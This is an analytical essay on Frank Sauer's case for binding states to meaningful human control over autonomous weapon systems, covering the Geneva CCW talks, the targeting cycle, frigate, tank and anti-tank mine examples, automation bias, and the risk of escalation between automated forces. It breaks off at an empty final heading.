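# Frank Sauer on meaningful human control over weapon systems

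## Why Sauer wants to regulate functions, not a class of weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Diplomats there call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. States disagree about whether they need new law and whether it should regulate a kind of weapon or the role people play when a weapon uses force. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, argues for regulating the role people play. He wants states to bind themselves to keeping meaningful human control over the use of force, so that people with enough understanding and time to decide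 control what a weapon does.

Sauer is Head of Research at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight at the Bundeswehr University Munich. He works mostly on nuclear issues and new military technologies, according to the Metis Institute's *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*. He has advised the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former soldiers. The German Foreign Office funds iPRAW, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). He also sits on an expert panel that Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE created to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the Future Combat Air System, a European defence project. Sauer criticises the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but he plays a leading part in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a scholars' association that helped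 found the campaign, according to the ICRC's *Frank Sauer*.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and used it in April 2013 in a commentary on British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's doctrine held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, provided its software properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the minister's promise excluded very little, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. Meaningful control, it argued, also required adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive human action to start the attack, and people who are accountable for the result.

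Three years later Article 36 (2016) reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together they imply that human control must be substantial, but they don't specify how substantial. Critics called the word "meaningful" vague, and Article 36 more or less agreed, replying that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states worked out what the control consists of. That is a fair answer, but it means that nobody can apply the phrase as a standard until states have done that work.

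The legal argument behind it is more definite. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions, which include calling off an attack when circumstances change. Article 36 interprets these as duties that humans must fulfil for each attack. If a machine moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, the word "attack" comes to mean a whole operation, and a commander gives a single approval for attacks that the law requires humans to judge individually.

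For that reason the original demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that the phrase soon circulated without those last three words, and that people then meant different things by it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, also lists "Control over what?" among its open questions. Sauer usually writes of control over the use of force, which is broader and needs to be specified further.

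### The targeting cycle

Sauer defines autonomy by the steps of an attack, which militaries call the targeting cycle or kill chain. An attacker has to find a possible target, fix its position, track it, select it for attack, engage it and then assess the effect. Machines already perform parts of this cycle alone. A drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation does some of the finding with nobody steering, but this does not make it an autonomous weapon. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) defines a weapon as autonomous when it completes the whole cycle, including selection and engagement, without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selection and engagement the critical functions, and most of the debate centres on them because whoever performs them decides on the use of force.

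By this measure, autonomous weapons are not new. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area waiting for enemy radars and attacks the ones it detects; no human selects the radar or approves the strike. Phalanx, a close-in defence system on warships, can fire at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a button, since there may be no time to press one. Patriot, a ground-based missile defence system that the German armed forces also use, can likewise select and engage targets without human input. Defence systems of this type have been in service for decades and do not depend on machine learning. Sauer still regards recent artificial intelligence as a powerful enabler, because it lets militaries extend the same function from a few niches to tanks, aircraft and much else.

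Early in the Geneva talks, some states proposed calling systems like Phalanx "automatic" rather than "autonomous". They used "automatic" for stationary machines that repeat a few pre-programmed actions within tight limits of time and place, and reserved "autonomous" for machines with more time and more room for manoeuvre. Sauer answers that engineers have no agreed boundary between the two words and often use them interchangeably. The car industry's standard for driving "automation" calls its highest level full vehicle "autonomy". The choice of word also makes no difference to whether a machine or a person performs a function. Sauer considers the weapon's target more important. Automatic fire at a mortar shell protects soldiers and raises no humanitarian concern, whereas the debate began with concern about machines targeting people.

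Sauer earlier relied on a distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), he classed Phalanx as "automatic", called it a precursor to autonomous weapons, and wrote that only precursors and technology demonstrators existed. Even then he conceded that the distinction was artificial and ignored a grey area. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), he counted both Harpy and Patriot as fully autonomous. In the same paper he proposed that Germany allow fully autonomous defence only against inanimate military objects, under time pressure, with a few pre-programmed actions, in uncluttered surroundings and from fixed installations. These are nearly the same features that had once made a system "automatic", but he now used them as conditions of use instead of a definition. That seems better, because an operator can breach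 a condition of use, while the label "automatic" applies to a weapon however it is used.

### Why he thinks defining LAWS was a mistake

The same reasoning leads Sauer to reject the search for a definition of LAWS that occupied much of the first two or three years in Geneva. He dislikes the term because force that does not kill can also be objectionable, as the ban on blinding lasers shows, and because "autonomy" wrongly implies that machines can reflect and take responsibility. But he objects mainly to the method. Arms control has usually defined a weapon exactly, such as a landmine, before limiting or banning it, and Sauer calls the attempt to do this for LAWS misconceived from the beginning.

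Almost any present or future weapon can acquire autonomous functions, often through software, so a list of criteria cannot reliably separate LAWS from other weapons. An inspector would see no difference between two identical vehicles, even if one required an operator's approval for every shot and the other did not. A system's sensors, software and launchers may also be spread over a network. The counting rules in older agreements therefore do not work for autonomous weapons. American and Soviet negotiators defined precisely what counted as a nuclear delivery system and then capped the numbers, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did much the same for conventional hardware. A cap on "autonomous" vehicles would mean little if a change of settings could move a vehicle in or out of the total.

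Sauer's argument is persuasive against counting weapons. It is weaker against defining them, because a treaty can define a weapon by what it does without counting it. His own remedy is also hard to inspect, because nobody can see from outside a vehicle whether its crew will have real control. He raised the verification problem himself in 2016, when he asked how anyone could tell whether a system was operating autonomously at a given moment, and he answered only that arms control would need creative solutions.

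### What worked for lasers and landmines

If autonomy does not define a category of weapons well, a campaign modeled on earlier weapons bans starts at a disadvantage. Sauer tested this with Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). Drawing on research into how international norms arise, they divided campaign strategy into how campaigners frame the issue, how they try to influence publics and governments, and which forum they choose. They then compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with two successful campaigns, which led to a CCW protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and a separate treaty on anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They mention cluster munitions only briefly.

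States banned blinding lasers when the weapons had hardly reached the battlefield. Campaigners could nonetheless rely on a fear that everyone understands and on the legal principle that weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical, technical, psychological and legal issues, and the United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it. The protocol covered only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and did not address accidental blinding.

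Landmines were a harder case because soldiers considered them lawful, defensive and useful. Field hospitals provided figures on the injured, photographers took pictures of them, and studies cast doubt on the weapon's military value. More than a thousand organisations joined the movement against landmines. When the CCW produced only a weak compromise, Canada opened separate negotiations, which took fourteen months. Decisions there required a two-thirds majority, and only states that backed a ban had a full vote. Opponents of cluster munitions, led by Norway, also moved their negotiations out of the CCW.

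Little of this carries over to autonomous weapons. They leave no characteristic wound, and in 2020 there were no photographs of victims or hospital figures. The term "killer robots" attracts press coverage but makes the matter sound like science fiction, which helps governments that would rather wait. The legal argument is also weaker. Campaigners said that autonomous weapons, like mines, cannot tell civilians from combatants, but software might eventually be able to. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer had already warned that anyone who rests the case on this point must accept the weapons once they can make the distinction. Militaries also have more to lose. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon and mines were at least partly replaceable, whereas autonomy promises to let whole forces react faster and operate without vulnerable radio links. No influential state had taken the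 lead on a ban, and only 30 parties to the CCW supported one.

Both of the earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison cannot show how often the same methods fail. Rosert and Sauer also say that they cannot rank the ingredients or name a combination that would be enough for success. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a campaign's message must fit its object, and that this campaign's message did not fit.

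Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because there were too few states to make a treaty elsewhere worthwhile. The obstacle within the CCW is that states decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a result. In 2016 Sauer reported that the convention had a reputation as "a place where good ideas go to die a slow death". Consensus is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require, so Rosert and Sauer proposed that supporters press for a majority vote. This had not happened by 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the expert group's mandate still called for elements of an instrument "by consensus". Stop Killer Robots (2026) has reminded states that they have another procedural option if they cannot agree on a negotiating mandate by consensus.

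### From a ban to an obligation

Sauer's demand changed along with his analysis. In *Arms Control Today* in 2016, he called a verifiable ban the most prudent outcome and described human control and a ban as two sides of the same coin. In his 2018 paper, he rejects any categorical line between autonomous and other weapons but still asks Germany to work for a CCW protocol banning LAWS. For the German forces, he proposes that software may select a target but that a human operator must approve it before the weapon engages, with an exception for the defensive systems.

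By 2020 a duty to retain human control had become the main proposal. Rosert and Sauer urged the campaign to stop calling for a ban and to call instead for this positive obligation, which states would write into humanitarian law. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer avoids the word "ban" for the same reason, and adds that a ban and an obligation, though two sides of the same coin, are still different ways of approaching the problem. A ban needs a list of forbidden objects, and whatever falls outside the list stays permitted. An obligation applies to every weapon and governs who does what at each step of the targeting cycle, which varies with the target and the setting.

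How far Sauer's position had changed is debatable. He and Rosert titled a June 2020 blog post "To ban killer robots, codify human control", which suggests that they still wanted a ban but had changed their approach to getting one. The approach was not entirely new. Article 36 had called for both a positive obligation and a ban in 2013, and Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) also combined prohibitions with positive obligations. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that the campaign was already moving in this direction when they published their criticism.

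### The case for a definition first

After the 2019 session, the chair of the Geneva expert group recorded "several different views on the need for definitions", and Sauer acknowledges that some states regard a shared definition as a precondition for progress. They make the traditional argument that nobody can regulate a thing without first saying what it is. Sauer suspects a number of them of using this argument to delay. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to the British Parliament, made a related complaint in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that disputes over the meaning of autonomy often displace the question of which weapons to permit, and why.

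Still, governments can have reasons other than delay for making the demand. A government that accepts a binding rule will want to know which of its weapons the rule covers, and uncertain scope makes it easier for each party to exempt its own. Supporters of strict rules recognise this too. The ICRC (2026), whose functional approach Sauer adopted, warned states not to weaken the characterisation of LAWS in the expert group's latest draft report, which it called the foundation for all the provisions that follow.

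The wording that states have been negotiating partly satisfies both camps. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Sauer had thought a definition was a false start, but this one is based on functions and does not mention size, shape or type of software. It also addresses two of his older objections. A system can still fit the description if it can be used without killing anyone, or if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. The word "can" also includes a weapon with an autonomous mode even while that mode is off. On its face, the description therefore covers Harpy, Phalanx and Patriot, so a commander could not determine from it alone which of them may fire, at what, or with how much supervision.

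## The frigate and the tank: how much control each use requires

Sauer thinks the amount of supervision a weapon needs depends on what people use it for, and he gives two examples in *Stepping back from the brink*. The first is the combat system of a navy frigate, which links the ship's sensors to its weapons. It is built to fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles, and the crew switches on its autonomous mode only for brief periods on the open sea, where there is little else to hit. Sauer considers the system under human control even though it selects and engages targets by itself. The second example is an AI-assisted gun that speeds up targeting on a battle tank in a city. Here he wants a human to trigger every shell, with enough awareness of the situation to make an informed decision.

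People control the frigate's system in advance, by restricting what it can fire at and by having the captain choose when and where to switch it on. No one on board triggers each shot. Those earlier choices are not enough for the tank, because civilians live in the city and the situation can change between one shell and the next. Sauer concludes that no single standard of meaningful human control fits every case. He offers a rough ordering, in which defence against incoming munitions is a worthwhile use of autonomy and "arguably all other targets" might require more human involvement.

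### Changing one condition at a time

The two examples differ in target, surroundings and length of use, so they do not show how much each matters. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), three researchers with leading roles in iPRAW, try to separate these influences in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*. They name three factors: the parameters of the attack (such as the type of target and the time frame), the surroundings of the target, and the interaction between human and machine. UNIDIR's *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) has nearly the same list. The factors depend on one another. If an attack could affect civilians and the weapon operates for days over a large area, people have to stay closely involved so they can react to surprises and revise their legal assessment. A system that intercepts missiles at sea probably needs looser supervision than one that stops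 combatants from crossing a land border.

The following is a rough illustration of how this reasoning applies to the frigate, not rules that Sauer or iPRAW has published. In the first case, the system may also engage aircraft. A radar track could then belong to an enemy bomber, an airliner or an allied jet, all with people on board, so a human would have to identify each aircraft before the system fires.

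If the frigate is in a busy strait and missiles are still the only target, nobody needs to deliberate about the missile, but the ship's own projectiles may hit a ferry or land on the shore. The captain would have to block certain directions of fire, or leave the autonomous mode off until an attack is likely. If the ship stays on the open sea but the mode stays on for a week, the captain's judgement goes out of date. The sea was clear when the mode was activated, but ships and aircraft come and go, so somebody has to renew the judgement at intervals. A larger area has a similar effect, since a captain who knows what is within ten kilometres of the ship may know little about what is a hundred kilometres away.

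The level of human control can be adjusted less for the tank than for the frigate. In an empty desert the danger to civilians nearly disappears, but the targets are still vehicles with crews, who may surrender or turn out to be allies. Sauer has given different answers about whether a machine may select such targets.

### Control by design and control in use

Sauer describes the frigate as under human control "in design and use", citing iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) for the phrase. Dahlmann and colleagues explain that at least one human must understand the situation and be able to intervene. Engineers must make both possible when they build the weapon (control by design), and commanders and operators must be able to do both during the operation (control in use). Sauer's colleagues at ICRAC welcomed iPRAW's distinction because stock terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are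 too crude to describe how people control a weapon.

iPRAW told the Geneva expert group in more detail what this requires. Operators have to follow the surroundings, because civilians may enter the area and a combatant may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. They also have to follow the state of the weapon itself, in order to notice a malfunction or a hacker before something terrible happens. They don't need to understand the software, but the interface must let them see why the system produced a particular result. If something fails, the weapon must stop using force immediately and make clear what it requires of the operator.

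Limits on time and area, which iPRAW calls "boxed autonomy", cannot replace good design. They may reduce the harm a weapon does within those limits, but they do not make it more predictable. If a frigate's software sometimes misidentifies airliners as missiles, limiting its use to five minutes will reduce the number of airliners it encounters but not the chance that it misidentifies each one.

The 2019 report also examines how human decisions relate to the legal concept of an "attack". An example in iPRAW's statement compares a system that intercepts incoming munitions with one that also fires back at their source, both without human intervention. Design and continued supervision can provide enough control over the interception. Permission to defend the ship or base does not cover the counterattack, which requires somebody to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal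 judgement before the weapon uses force.

In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues pointed out that a shell's speed and trajectory show only where it came from. The attackers may have set up a mortar in a residential area and fired it by remote control. A commander would therefore have to judge whether there is a legitimate target at that spot, whether military necessity requires attacking it, and what response would be proportionate.

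A captain who activates the frigate's defences does not know exactly when or where they will fire. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) treats this as a central difficulty for control over any weapon that fires when its sensors detect a pre-set pattern. The captain can still judge whether anything other than a missile could fit the pattern, what else is in range and how long that assessment will remain valid. According to iPRAW's *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018), this control is enough only if it reflects the operator's intention well enough to establish legal accountability and ethical responsibility for what follows.

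### A scale with five levels

Before he adopted this flexible approach, Sauer worked with a fixed scale. He led a task force of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party. In its 2018 volume, the task force (Amoroso and colleagues) adapted the scale from older research on how people supervise automated machines.

| Level | What the human does | The task force's view |
|---|---|---|
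| 1 | Deliberates about the target before every attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that software provides | Acceptable with enough time and attention to assess them |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | The minimum, despite a known tendency to trust the software |
| 4 | Has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting or attacking the target | Unacceptable, except for defence against munitions |

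The exception at level 5 covers systems like the German MANTIS, which shoots down incoming shells and rockets. Its conditions resemble those Sauer proposed for the German forces in the same year, but go further in some respects. Operators must monitor the system constantly and be able to shut it down quickly. It must be nearly impossible to tamper with the system in the field to make it fire at other targets, and it must be incapable of attacking people or anything with people inside. The task force also required a fixed base. It counted a gun on a ship as fixed, in the same way as a robot arm bolted to the deck, so this requirement does not exclude a frigate.

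A scale like this is easier to apply than a general appeal to context, but the task force applied it inconsistently. It set level 3 as the minimum, though it also cited evidence that people perform badly at that level. In its closing recommendations, it said that the German forces need a human who deliberates about a target before any individual attack, which is how level 1 is described. A tank crew that approves whatever the software selects would meet the minimum but not the closing recommendation.

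Two members of the task force, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019), developed the idea further in a paper for ICRAC. They wanted to replace the "placeholder" of meaningful human control with more precise content. Their model sets default levels of control and allows exceptions, including milder control for some defensive systems. Sauer cites them to support his claim that no single standard fits every weapon. His approach and theirs should lead to the same conclusion about the frigate.

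The two approaches could lead to different results for a weapon that nobody has discussed yet. Under a default, a state that wants looser control has to argue for an exception, but if everything depends on context, it can declare its control adequate in the circumstances. Sauer's remark that all targets other than munitions might need more human involvement points towards a default, but he qualifies it with "arguably" and "might", so it would not bind anyone. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model seems the safer starting point for a treaty.

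### A mine that recognises a tank

Sauer's third case goes beyond the 2018 exception. Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland have since begun planning defensive lines with anti-vehicle mines. In *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), Sauer argues that AI could make such mines safer and that nobody needs to fear weapon autonomy in this application.

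Sauer starts with PARM, a German anti-tank mine with 1980s technology. It stands on a tripod beside the road and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable across the road. A car can cross the cable safely, but a tank compresses it enough to set off the mine. Sauer counts this as a crude form of autonomous target selection. A heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre could also trigger the mine by pressing on the cable at a single point. PARM deactivates itself after a time, but nobody can switch it off remotely. The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, permits PARM.

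Sauer then imagines a successor that soldiers could switch on and off over an encrypted network. It would keep the cable and add a heat-sensitive camera, a microphone and machine-learning software. It would fire only if an object was as heavy as a main battle tank and also looked, sounded and gave off heat like a Russian T-72.

He assesses both mines by three criteria, which together form his most compact definition of meaningful human control. Foreseeability means operators can anticipate what the weapon will do after activation. Administrability means they can retake control at any point, and traceability means somebody can, as a result, be held responsible for the outcome. The new mine does better on all three. It is less likely to hit the wrong vehicle, and its owners can switch it off to let their own troops pass or to clear the field after the war.

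This is a good argument for replacing the old mine with the new one, but it does not show that the new one meets the standard. By Sauer's definition, the old PARM fails because nobody can retake control of it. The new mine would also fail if it lost its radio link, and he leaves open whether it should then disable itself. If it did, an enemy could perhaps clear a path by jamming the signal.

Sauer also leaves open how reliable the mine must be, asking whether one false alarm in a million would be good enough or whether it should be one in ten million. The answer depends on how much civilian traffic the road carries. If the figure applies to each passing vehicle, a single mine with an error rate of one in a million, on a road with a thousand civilian vehicles a day, would fire at one of them about once every three years. A hundred such mines along the same road would do so about every ten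 days if their errors were independent. On a closed border track, the same error rate might hardly matter. An opponent could also cause more errors by manipulating the data or deceiving the camera, which is one reason Sauer considers keeping the old cable as a safeguard.

The target is a bigger problem for Sauer's position because a T-72 has a crew, and the 2018 task force had ruled out level 5 for anything with people inside. That rule would make both the AI mine and the old PARM unacceptable. Sauer acknowledges that he has argued against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but replies that states already accept the practice for anti-tank mines. Long acceptance shows that a practice is lawful, but it does not resolve the ethical objection.

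Sauer keeps the concession narrow, calling anti-tank mines a niche case. His argument relies on the weapon being stationary, its target profile being tight and the target being military by nature. The soldiers who lay a mine also know exactly where it will fire, even if they don't know when. Soldiers who sent out a drone with the same software to search a province for T-72s would not know where it would fire, so his approval of the mine does not extend to the drone.

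### Is the standard too vague?

People have long complained that "meaningful" is vague, and governments can exploit that vagueness. Dahlmann and colleagues write that in Geneva, Russia has accepted the principle of human control but wants each state to work out the details for itself.

Dahlmann and colleagues concede that any formula will be an approximation, because no definition fits every operation. The law of armed conflict is already similarly imprecise. It forbids excessive civilian harm without setting a numerical limit, and leaves what counts as excessive to the judgement of a "reasonable military commander".

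The law also sets a minimum. McFarland observes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that the law specifies no particular degree of intervention, but requires that people be able to intervene enough to meet their normal legal duties. One of these is to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. To perform that duty, a tank commander must be able to see the target and stop the shot. This minimum settles the clear cases, but not what a mine should do when its link fails, and there the objection still has force.

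### Operators who trust the machine

Even when a rule is clear, operators may be unable to do what it requires. Amoroso and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment on controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only approved a target were significantly less accurate than people who chose from a list. Psychologists call this automation bias. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* attributes it partly to quick, automatic reasoning, which builds a coherent story from the available evidence and ignores what is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle can look like an enemy to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

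Lack of time makes this worse. Amoroso and colleagues connect errors such as a US Patriot battery's shooting down of a British Tornado in the 2003 Iraq war with giving operators only a short time to veto. They also admit that crews hardly ever have time to veto an interception by a system like MANTIS. The crew can shut the system down once something has gone wrong, but that doesn't give them a veto over each shot. Human supervision on the frigate therefore offers little protection against the first mistake, and preventing it depends almost entirely on the restrictions that people set beforehand.

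Sauer requires the tank's gunner to have enough awareness to make an informed decision, which already rules out just confirming what the screen shows. But the gun is meant to speed up targeting, and a gunner who takes time to look around loses some of that speed. iPRAW replies that automation can also improve control by giving operators more frequent updates and earlier chances to intervene. That seems plausible for software that warns of civilians nearby, but less so for software that presents one target and waits for approval. The experiment suggests that the tank's designers should at least make the gunner choose the target.

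Some critics would drop the emphasis on human judgement at the trigger. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. CNA concludes that militaries should concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks, by whatever process works. The figures show that having a human at the trigger does not guarantee correct identification, but they do not show that a machine would have done better. iPRAW has asked states for examples in which autonomy improved precision in selecting targets, not just in hitting them.

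### Designers and planners

The frigate example also seems to support a different complaint, that the debate focuses too much on the operator. If the important decisions come earlier, rules for the operator don't cover the people who made those decisions. An article in Just Security describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators over a system's whole lifetime, rather than one person's act at one moment.

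Sauer and iPRAW can accept most of this. Control by design is a requirement for developers, and in his essay on mines Sauer calls for control throughout the weapon's life. iPRAW says its concept also works when several people share authority, and Dahlmann and colleagues want human control to begin with the decisions made before a target is selected.

But this broader view makes it easier to claim control where there is little. Amoroso and colleagues describe a Dutch idea of a "wider loop", in which humans take part by planning the attack before they launch the weapon. On a generous reading, that would cover a munition that searches for targets for hours over territory its planners have never seen. The ICRC's approach, as Dahlmann and colleagues summarise it, guards against this by requiring the last human decision to be reasonably close in time and space to the weapon's effect. The frigate's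 captain meets that requirement by switching the system on for a few minutes and staying aboard. A programmer who finished work on the tank's software two years earlier does not meet it, however careful the work was, so the tank still needs its gunner.

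## Two automated forces in a crisis, and a machine that selects a person

Sauer accepts that autonomy would make weapons more effective. Someone who flies a drone by remote control has to wait for its pictures, decide, and send a command back, so a drone that decides on board can fire first. Sauer considers this speed the main reason militaries want autonomy. A weapon without a radio link is also harder to detect, jam or hijack. Autonomy also lets one person oversee dozens or even hundreds of machines, which saves personnel and makes swarms possible. Swarms are large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves and can overwhelm a defence by attacking from many sides.

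Sauer thinks the risks outweigh these benefits for two reasons. The strategic reason concerns a crisis in which both sides have such weapons, and the ethical one concerns a machine selecting a person as a target.

### Two swarms in a crisis

Sauer wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund and fellow member of ICRAC. The paper takes its idea of stability from the Cold War. American analysts in the 1980s called a weapon destabilising if it gave a state in a crisis more reason to attack quickly, before anyone could collect reliable information. Missiles with several warheads had this effect because they increased the fear of a first strike and so the pressure to launch on warning.

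Altmann and Sauer imagine two states in a severe political crisis, each with swarms deployed close to the other's. A swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire, so both sides program their swarms to evade or shoot back within a fraction of a second of detecting signs of attack. Then a sensor registers a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or an opposing drone turns suddenly, and the software fires even though there was no attack. The other swarm is now under attack and fires back, and the crisis may become a war before either commander understands what is happening.

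Engineers could not rule this out beforehand, because rival armies don't test their swarms against each other and nobody can predict every way two complex programs may interact. Altmann and Sauer point to similar accidents in commerce. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply, until the exchange's circuit breakers suspended trading. Two armies have no authority above them that could step in like this, as Altmann pointed out again in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (2026).

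The textbook is a weaker example than the crash. Its price rose over several weeks before one of the sellers stepped in, so it illustrates unforeseen interaction but not speed. Unlike trades, weapons have to travel to their targets, so the scenario is most plausible where the two forces are already close together, as Altmann and Sauer assume they are. They also say that this kind of escalation would occur only between opponents who both have autonomous weapons.

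During the Cold War, people acted as the circuit breaker. Early-warning systems on both sides reported attacks that were not happening, once because somebody had fed a training tape into the system by accident. Officers had time to check, since missiles needed ten to thirty minutes to arrive and bombers needed hours. Sauer's main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a satellite reported several American missile launches. Petrov judged that it was a false alarm, partly because the supposed attack seemed odd and partly because he did not fully trust the system. (Sauer places this during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which in fact took place some weeks later.)

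He contrasts Petrov with a simulated attack on a ship that the US Air Force presented in 2019. A satellite found the ship, other machines passed on the data, and a person aboard an American destroyer made the only human decision, which was to fire. If the navy removed that person, an error by the satellite could lead to a missile launch without anyone checking it. But Petrov's example also shows that the person needs time and a willingness to doubt the machine. An officer with ten seconds and complete faith in the satellite would probably have confirmed the attack.

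Sauer cites the closest thing to direct evidence, a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Players set their forces to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case, the machines then used force in a situation the players had not anticipated and did not want to fight over. One game outcome can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a real crisis, but it makes the mechanism more than a thought experiment.

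Autonomous weapons could also tempt a state to attack deliberately. Swarms of cheap drones are hard to stop and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, which Altmann and Sauer think would reward whoever moves first. Swarms might also search for mobile nuclear missiles or damage the antennas that a nuclear force depends on. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship built to follow submarines, could threaten the missiles a state keeps at sea for retaliation. Sauer concedes that experts dispute how vulnerable submarines will become and that no single project of this kind will upset the nuclear balance. But he claims that the fear of losing its nuclear weapons would alone make a state quicker to use them.

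### Could speed deter an attack?

Speed might also make war less likely. A state planning a surprise attack has less to gain if the victim's weapons will respond at once, even if their radio links are jammed and their commanders are dead. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin took this reasoning furthest in 2019, arguing that America needs a "Dead Hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation. Sauer cites them as the exception, since almost nobody else wants to automate that decision.

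The RAND game gives Sauer part of an answer, because its players had switched to "full auto" in order to deter. A threat that no human can call off may be more credible, but it also means that nobody can intervene after a false alarm. This shows that there is a danger, but not that it outweighs the benefit, and neither of his two articles compares the attacks that automation might prevent with the wars it might start. The argument for deterrence is strongest for systems that only shoot down missiles, which Sauer accepts anyway. They make a surprise attack less promising and are unlikely to start a war on their own, because they cannot hit the other side's forces.

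The harder problem for him is that a state may not be safe if it alone shows restraint. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. In *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, an International Reports interview from before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Sauer calls this a classic security dilemma, in which each side builds the weapons because it cannot be sure that the other won't. His solution is a binding agreement, since the shared risk of escalation is greater than the risk any one state runs by falling behind. That is a reason for all states to agree, but it doesn't settle what a government should do while its rivals refuse.

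An agreement would also need a way to expose cheating. Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" in every relevant weapon to securely record the sensor data and the commands passed between the machine and its operators. After a suspected violation, a state would hand the encrypted records to an international body. This is more specific than Sauer's earlier hope for creative solutions, and it avoids the problem that an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. But the records would identify who broke the rule only after the fighting had started.

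### Who can get the software

Sauer also argues that technologically advanced states have little to gain from a race, because they could not keep their lead. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state programme, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and hackers can steal. Much of the other technology comes from civilian industry. Altmann and Sauer mention the laser sensors of self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They thought a state with armed drones could already make one fire when it recognised a simple pattern. With this in mind, Hansen and Sauer concluded in *Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2019) that America's pursuit of autonomy would bring it no net gain in security over the medium and long run.

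In 2020 Sauer used armed drones as an indicator of how quickly autonomy might spread. He cited New America Foundation figures, from before the full-scale war in Ukraine, showing that 38 countries had armed drones and twelve had carried out strikes with them. Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State also had them.

More recent evidence supports part of his forecast. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes how Iran built up its drone programme under sanctions by buying civilian components and using expertise its scientists had gained at Western universities. It also reports heavy use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. But its table of examples lists both weapons it places in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, as having a "human in the loop". The two systems it lists as operating without one, Harpy and an American cluster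 bomb with heat sensors, are decades-old designs. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), the German parliament's research service, reports that both armies in Ukraine use drones and loitering munitions especially for reconnaissance and for finding artillery targets, which are early steps in the targeting cycle.

Drones have spread much as Sauer expected, but there is less evidence than the headline claims suggest that machines now widely select and attack targets themselves. That evidence may understate the change, because a software update can give a drone this ability without changing how it looks. Neither source describes two autonomous forces reacting to each other, so his escalation scenario has not yet been tested in war.

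### Why the ability to recognise civilians does not settle the matter

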